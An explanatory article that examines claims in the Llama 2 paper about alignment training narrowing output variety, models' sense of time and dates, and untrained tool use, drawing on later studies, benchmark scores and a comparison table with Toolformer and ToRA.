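Yang and colleagues' results on science and maths questions fit the part of the claim about factual prompts. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the aligned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

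Their most useful result for creative prompts separates the stages of training. On story writing, SFT reduced one publicly released series of models from 4.05 effective choices to 2.35. PPO reduced this only to 2.17, as did direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Most of the narrowing happened before any preference training, so an RLHF model could look much like an SFT model on creative prompts, as Meta found. The pattern isn't universal. In OLMo-2, another open model family, SFT caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters, but DPO did at 13 billion.

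Karouzos and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training recipe in Olmo 3, the next generation of that family. They measured variety in meaning across 15 tasks. The ordinary chat model lost 38% of the base model's variety at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% in a final stage of reinforcement learning. A version that reasons before answering lost 62% at SFT and almost nothing net afterwards. They link the difference to training data, since the reasoning model was trained on the outputs of only two other models. The final stage used automatically checkable rewards, so it wasn't RLHF, but it did sharply narrow the chat model's factual answers on school maths problems, where it alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

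### Different words, similar stories

Self-BLEU can also miss a loss of variety on creative prompts. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 stories written for the same prompt and found that the reasoning model scored much higher than the base model for variety in wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for variety in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). By another of their measures, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the final models' to about 2.6. For school maths problems, the final models' figure was 1.3.

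Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a small example of this in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, and printed three results. In all three, the doctor was called Amelia and was caring for or grieving over an ailing or elderly relative. Raising the temperature may not help much, since *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites an experiment in which temperature correlated only very weakly with creativity.

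Some of the lost variety comes from bad outputs, so less variety isn't always worse. An AI judge preferred the final Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, just 38% of the lost variety was still missing on one set of programming problems, but 83% was still missing on a test of following precise instructions. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models have more variety among their high-quality outputs. A base model may write many different stories but few readable ones, so a less varied model can still give a user more good stories to choose from.

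RLHF can also preserve more variety if developers train for it. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a modified method whose outputs varied more in wording than the SFT model's, on measures including Self-BLEU.

Meta's claim holds up fairly well for factual prompts, where raising the temperature changes the answers much less after alignment training. Creative answers stay more varied than factual ones, but they can lose much of their variety in meaning, which Self-BLEU doesn't measure. The idea that RLHF learns a different temperature for each kind of prompt is plausible but unproven, since a single factor could produce the pattern that Touvron and colleagues describe.

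## The claims about a sense of time and untrained tool use

Llama 2-Chat also surprised its developers by relating what it knew to a given date and by writing calls to outside tools without any training in tool use. Both abilities depend a lot on what the model had already learned in pretraining.

### A thousand dated examples

To give the chat model a concept of time, Touvron and colleagues collected 1,000 SFT examples about specific dates. Each included the date of the question and the date of the event it asked about. One question was "How long ago did Barack Obama become president?" Obama took office on 20 January 2009, so the right answer is two and a half years if the question is dated 20 July 2011, and fourteen and a half if it is dated 20 July 2023. The team recorded the event's date because the question makes no sense if it is dated before the event, such as in 2005.

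The team then tried dozens of prompts by hand and reported "a robust capability to organize its knowledge in a temporal manner". They gave no score and no results for a model without the 1,000 examples. Since the training was supervised, the result is not evidence that RLHF had an effect.

The Llama 2 paper concluded that language models learn more about time from next-token prediction than people had assumed, even though the training text comes in random order. This is plausible because a thousand fine-tuning examples can cover only a small part of history, so the model must have learned most of its dates in pretraining. The random order is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because shuffling documents doesn't remove the dates in them.

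A "sense of time" can mean any of several abilities. A model may know when events happened and so be able to order them. It may be able to answer as of a stated date, for example by naming who was president in 2011. Or it may account for how much time has passed since the user's last message. Answering the Obama question requires the first ability and some subtraction.

### Dates inside the base model

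The best evidence on a sense of time comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Gurnee and Tegmark. They gave the Llama 2 base models the names of about 37,500 historical figures, the titles of 31,300 songs, films and books, and 28,400 *New York Times* headlines, and recorded the models' internal activations at the end of each one. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a date from a weighted sum of those activations.

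The probe's predictions for names it had not seen, using the 70-billion-parameter model, had an $R^2$ of 0.835 for the year a historical figure died, 0.885 for release dates and 0.746 for headlines. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average date. Predictions using the 7-billion-parameter model were worse, especially for headlines, where the $R^2$ was 0.564. More flexible probes hardly improved on the linear ones.

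A probe might succeed by learning separately what each period looks like, so Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted it with whole centuries, decades or years left out. For the largest model, the error on historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

This shows that the activations contain the dates, but not that the model uses them. To test whether it does, the researchers found a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity followed release dates, and set it to different values while the model completed sentences such as "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used the same collection of works to recover a curve of release dates from the same model's activations.

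These results support Touvron and colleagues' conclusion about pretraining much better than their own manual tests do. They also make the 1,000 examples look less important, since the base model could already place events in time.

### Answering as of a given date

Having many dated facts in its training data doesn't determine which of them a model uses. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on a new set of 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. The model's pretraining data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

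The model's answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when an answer counted as correct if it had been right in any year since 2000. So the model often gave outdated answers.

Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples, raised the score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning instead on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9 with no date in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, and they argue that the fine-tuning brought out existing knowledge. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years generally didn't move the model towards recent facts. Ordinary instruction training didn't help either, since Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 with general SFT, scored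 16.2.

This makes it more plausible that Meta's 1,000 dated examples could have had a large effect. But putting a date in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, and even the best score for 2022 was low. "Robust" seems too strong for this ability, although Zhao and colleagues did not test Llama 2-Chat.

A newer study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a stated date changes less than it appears to. It measured which year a model treats as the present by asking the model what year it is and by checking whether it continued phrases such as "In 2021 there" with "was" or "is". The year implied by the model's grammar was the first for which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones.

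In 13 base models, the year implied by grammar was within 0.85 years of the end of the pretraining data on average. Counting how often years and tenses occurred together in the training text gave similar results for the two models checked, which shows how a model can learn about time from shuffled documents. The year models gave when asked came from later training. Before SFT, these two models gave inconsistent answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of pretraining. After SFT, their answer was always 2023.

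When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt, the models stated that year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their grammar changed to match only 1.7% of the time. The researchers didn't test Llama 2. Still, the result is a reason not to infer too much from a chat model's correct answers about the date, because SFT can teach a model what to say about the date without changing its other time-related behaviour.

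### Noticing that time has passed

A model can't learn from training text how long ago the user's last message arrived. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model doesn't have access to its own speed either. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, but the text doesn't show which. The system around the model has to supply the time, and the model then has to use it.

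Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models consider how much time has passed when deciding whether to call a tool again. In each test conversation, a model looks something up with a tool, time passes, and the user asks a follow-up question. The model should repeat a day-old lookup of a share price, for example, but not one of the Earth's radius. The researchers varied how much time passed, asked people whether the model should call the tool again, and kept the 3,016 cases where the answer was clear.

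They scored 18 models on how often they made the same choice as people, weighting the two kinds of case equally so that random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, even in cases where people saw no need. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect, but training on examples of the right choice helped a great deal.

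*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in more recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand, and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The models reliably checked the clock, but some wrote in their reasoning that the appointment had passed and still told the user to prepare for it.

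This error disappeared completely when the researchers told the models outright that the event's date had passed. But models that stopped treating the event as upcoming often made a different mistake by assuming that the user had attended.

The example printed in the Llama 2 paper requires only a comparison, which is easier than the subtraction in Meta's Obama question. "How long ago?" asks for a calculation with dates, while the answer to a question about plans for the evening only depends on a date.

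### Calling tools without training

Touvron and colleagues wrote that tool use "can spontaneously emerge from alignment in a zero-shot manner", meaning without worked examples. Their evidence is a transcript in which Llama 2-Chat uses a sequence of tools. They say the model inferred what the tools were for and what arguments to give them from the meaning of the words alone. Meta's annotators had never written examples of tool use. One transcript shows that this can happen, but not how often the model picks the wrong tool or writes a call that fails.

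The team also gave the model a calculator and tested it on three sets of arithmetic word problems. It scored 67.1 on ASDiv, 69.2 on SVAMP and 82.4 on MAWPS. The team compared these results with those of Toolformer, the earlier Meta model that Scialom had worked on, which scored 40.4, 29.4 and 44.0.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had trained their model specifically to call tools. They started from GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a handful of examples of how to write calls to each of five tools, including a calculator and a calendar. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into a large collection of ordinary text. The team ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict:

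$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

Here $L^+$ is the model's prediction loss on the following words when it has the call and its result. $L^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with neither the call nor its result and one with the call but no result. $\tau$ is a threshold. In a passage comparing temperatures on Venus, a call dividing 735 by 499 reduced the loss by 1.59, because the text went on to give the answer, 1.47. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23, which was useless and slightly increased the loss. Finally, the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful calls left in.

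Toolformer could not chain tools because its method generated the calls for each tool separately, so its training data had no examples of one tool's output becoming another's input. Llama 2-Chat's transcript is therefore a qualitative advance, even if it is a single case.

### What the calculator added

The arithmetic scores are much weaker evidence. Toolformer's developers tested it with tool calls on and off, so they could measure what the calculator contributed. The Llama 2 paper omits Toolformer's score with tool calls off and has no such score for Llama 2-Chat. It also has no scores for the Llama 2 base or SFT models, and doesn't give the prompt or the size of the chat model.

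In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) provide some of the missing comparisons by testing other versions of Llama 2 on the same problem sets, with and without tools. The table combines their results with those from the Toolformer and Llama 2 papers.

| Model | Tool | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, calls switched off | None | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
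| Toolformer | Calculator | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 2 base, 7B | None | 50.7 | 38.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 base, 70B | None | 76.0 | 73.6 | 92.4 |
| Llama 2 base, 70B | Runs its own programs | 71.9 | 74.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama 2 70B with SFT on maths | None | 71.3 | 64.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat | Calculator | 67.1 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

The smallest Llama 2 base model, which is about Toolformer's size, did better without any tool than Toolformer did with a calculator. Most of Llama 2-Chat's lead over Toolformer could therefore come from a better base model.

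The comparison is rough because Gou and colleagues gave the base models worked examples in the prompt, which Toolformer didn't get, and because their MAWPS figure is an average over four parts of that set. The version with SFT on maths got no worked examples, so it is a somewhat fairer comparison. It also used no tool, and its scores are close to Llama 2-Chat's.

A calculator also may not help a large model much on problems this easy. Letting the 70-billion-parameter base model run programs lowered its score by 4 points on ASDiv and raised it by 1 point or less on the other two. On GSM-Hard, which has awkwardly large numbers, the same change raised its score from 36.0 to 50.0. The Llama 2 paper's scores don't show whether Llama 2-Chat gained anything from its calculator.

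### Code in the training data

Even if Llama 2-Chat did use its tools well, the ability may not have come from alignment. A tool call usually looks like a line of code, with a function's name followed by its arguments in brackets, and the public web is full of such lines and explanations of them. After pretraining alone, the largest Llama 2 model solved 29.9% of the short programming problems in HumanEval without worked examples. Although Meta's annotations did not train the model to use tools, it had probably seen many function calls during pretraining.

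Toolformer's method relied on the same fact. GPT-J had no alignment training, but after seeing a few examples it could write enough sensible tool calls for the team to build a training set from them.

Alignment probably adds the ability to use tools from a description, without examples. A chat model treats "you can use a calculator" as an instruction, which a base model may not. On this account, the notation for tool calls still comes from pretraining. Meta could have tested this by giving the base, SFT and RLHF versions the same descriptions of the same tools. If the SFT version did as well as the RLHF version, RLHF would not be needed to explain the result.

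### Training models to use tools

Training still improved Llama 2's results with tools. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 69,000 solutions that mixed written reasoning with programs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.7%, compared with 18.3% for the base model when it was only prompted to write programs. Part of that gain may come from practice at maths, since some of the training problems came from the same collection. On MAWPS, where the base model already scored above 90%, the gain was one point.

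Meta made the same choice for Llama 3. In 2024 Scialom told Latent Space that the model was fine-tuned for tool use, including calling functions from a description and running code over several steps. He said he had worked on chat models, including Llama 2, between Toolformer and Llama 3 because Toolformer was of limited use without a model that was good at following instructions.

His evidence came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that he and others had published the year before. He recalled that agents built on GPT-3.5 scored about zero, while those built on GPT-4 scored between 30% and 60%. He attributed the difference to a threshold in intelligence, which included the ability to call functions without examples and to follow instructions with a page of constraints. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 in many ways, so the scores can't show that instruction following was the cause.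 The software around the model mattered too. By his account, GPT-4 alone scored at most about 5% on the easiest level, while agents that let it plan and use tools reached 60%.

Agents now use tools routinely, and current tests require much more than using a calculator. *Words to World* (2026) had coding agents operate a simulated home, where they had to schedule actions and check that these took effect on time. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5, met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of the two models tested.
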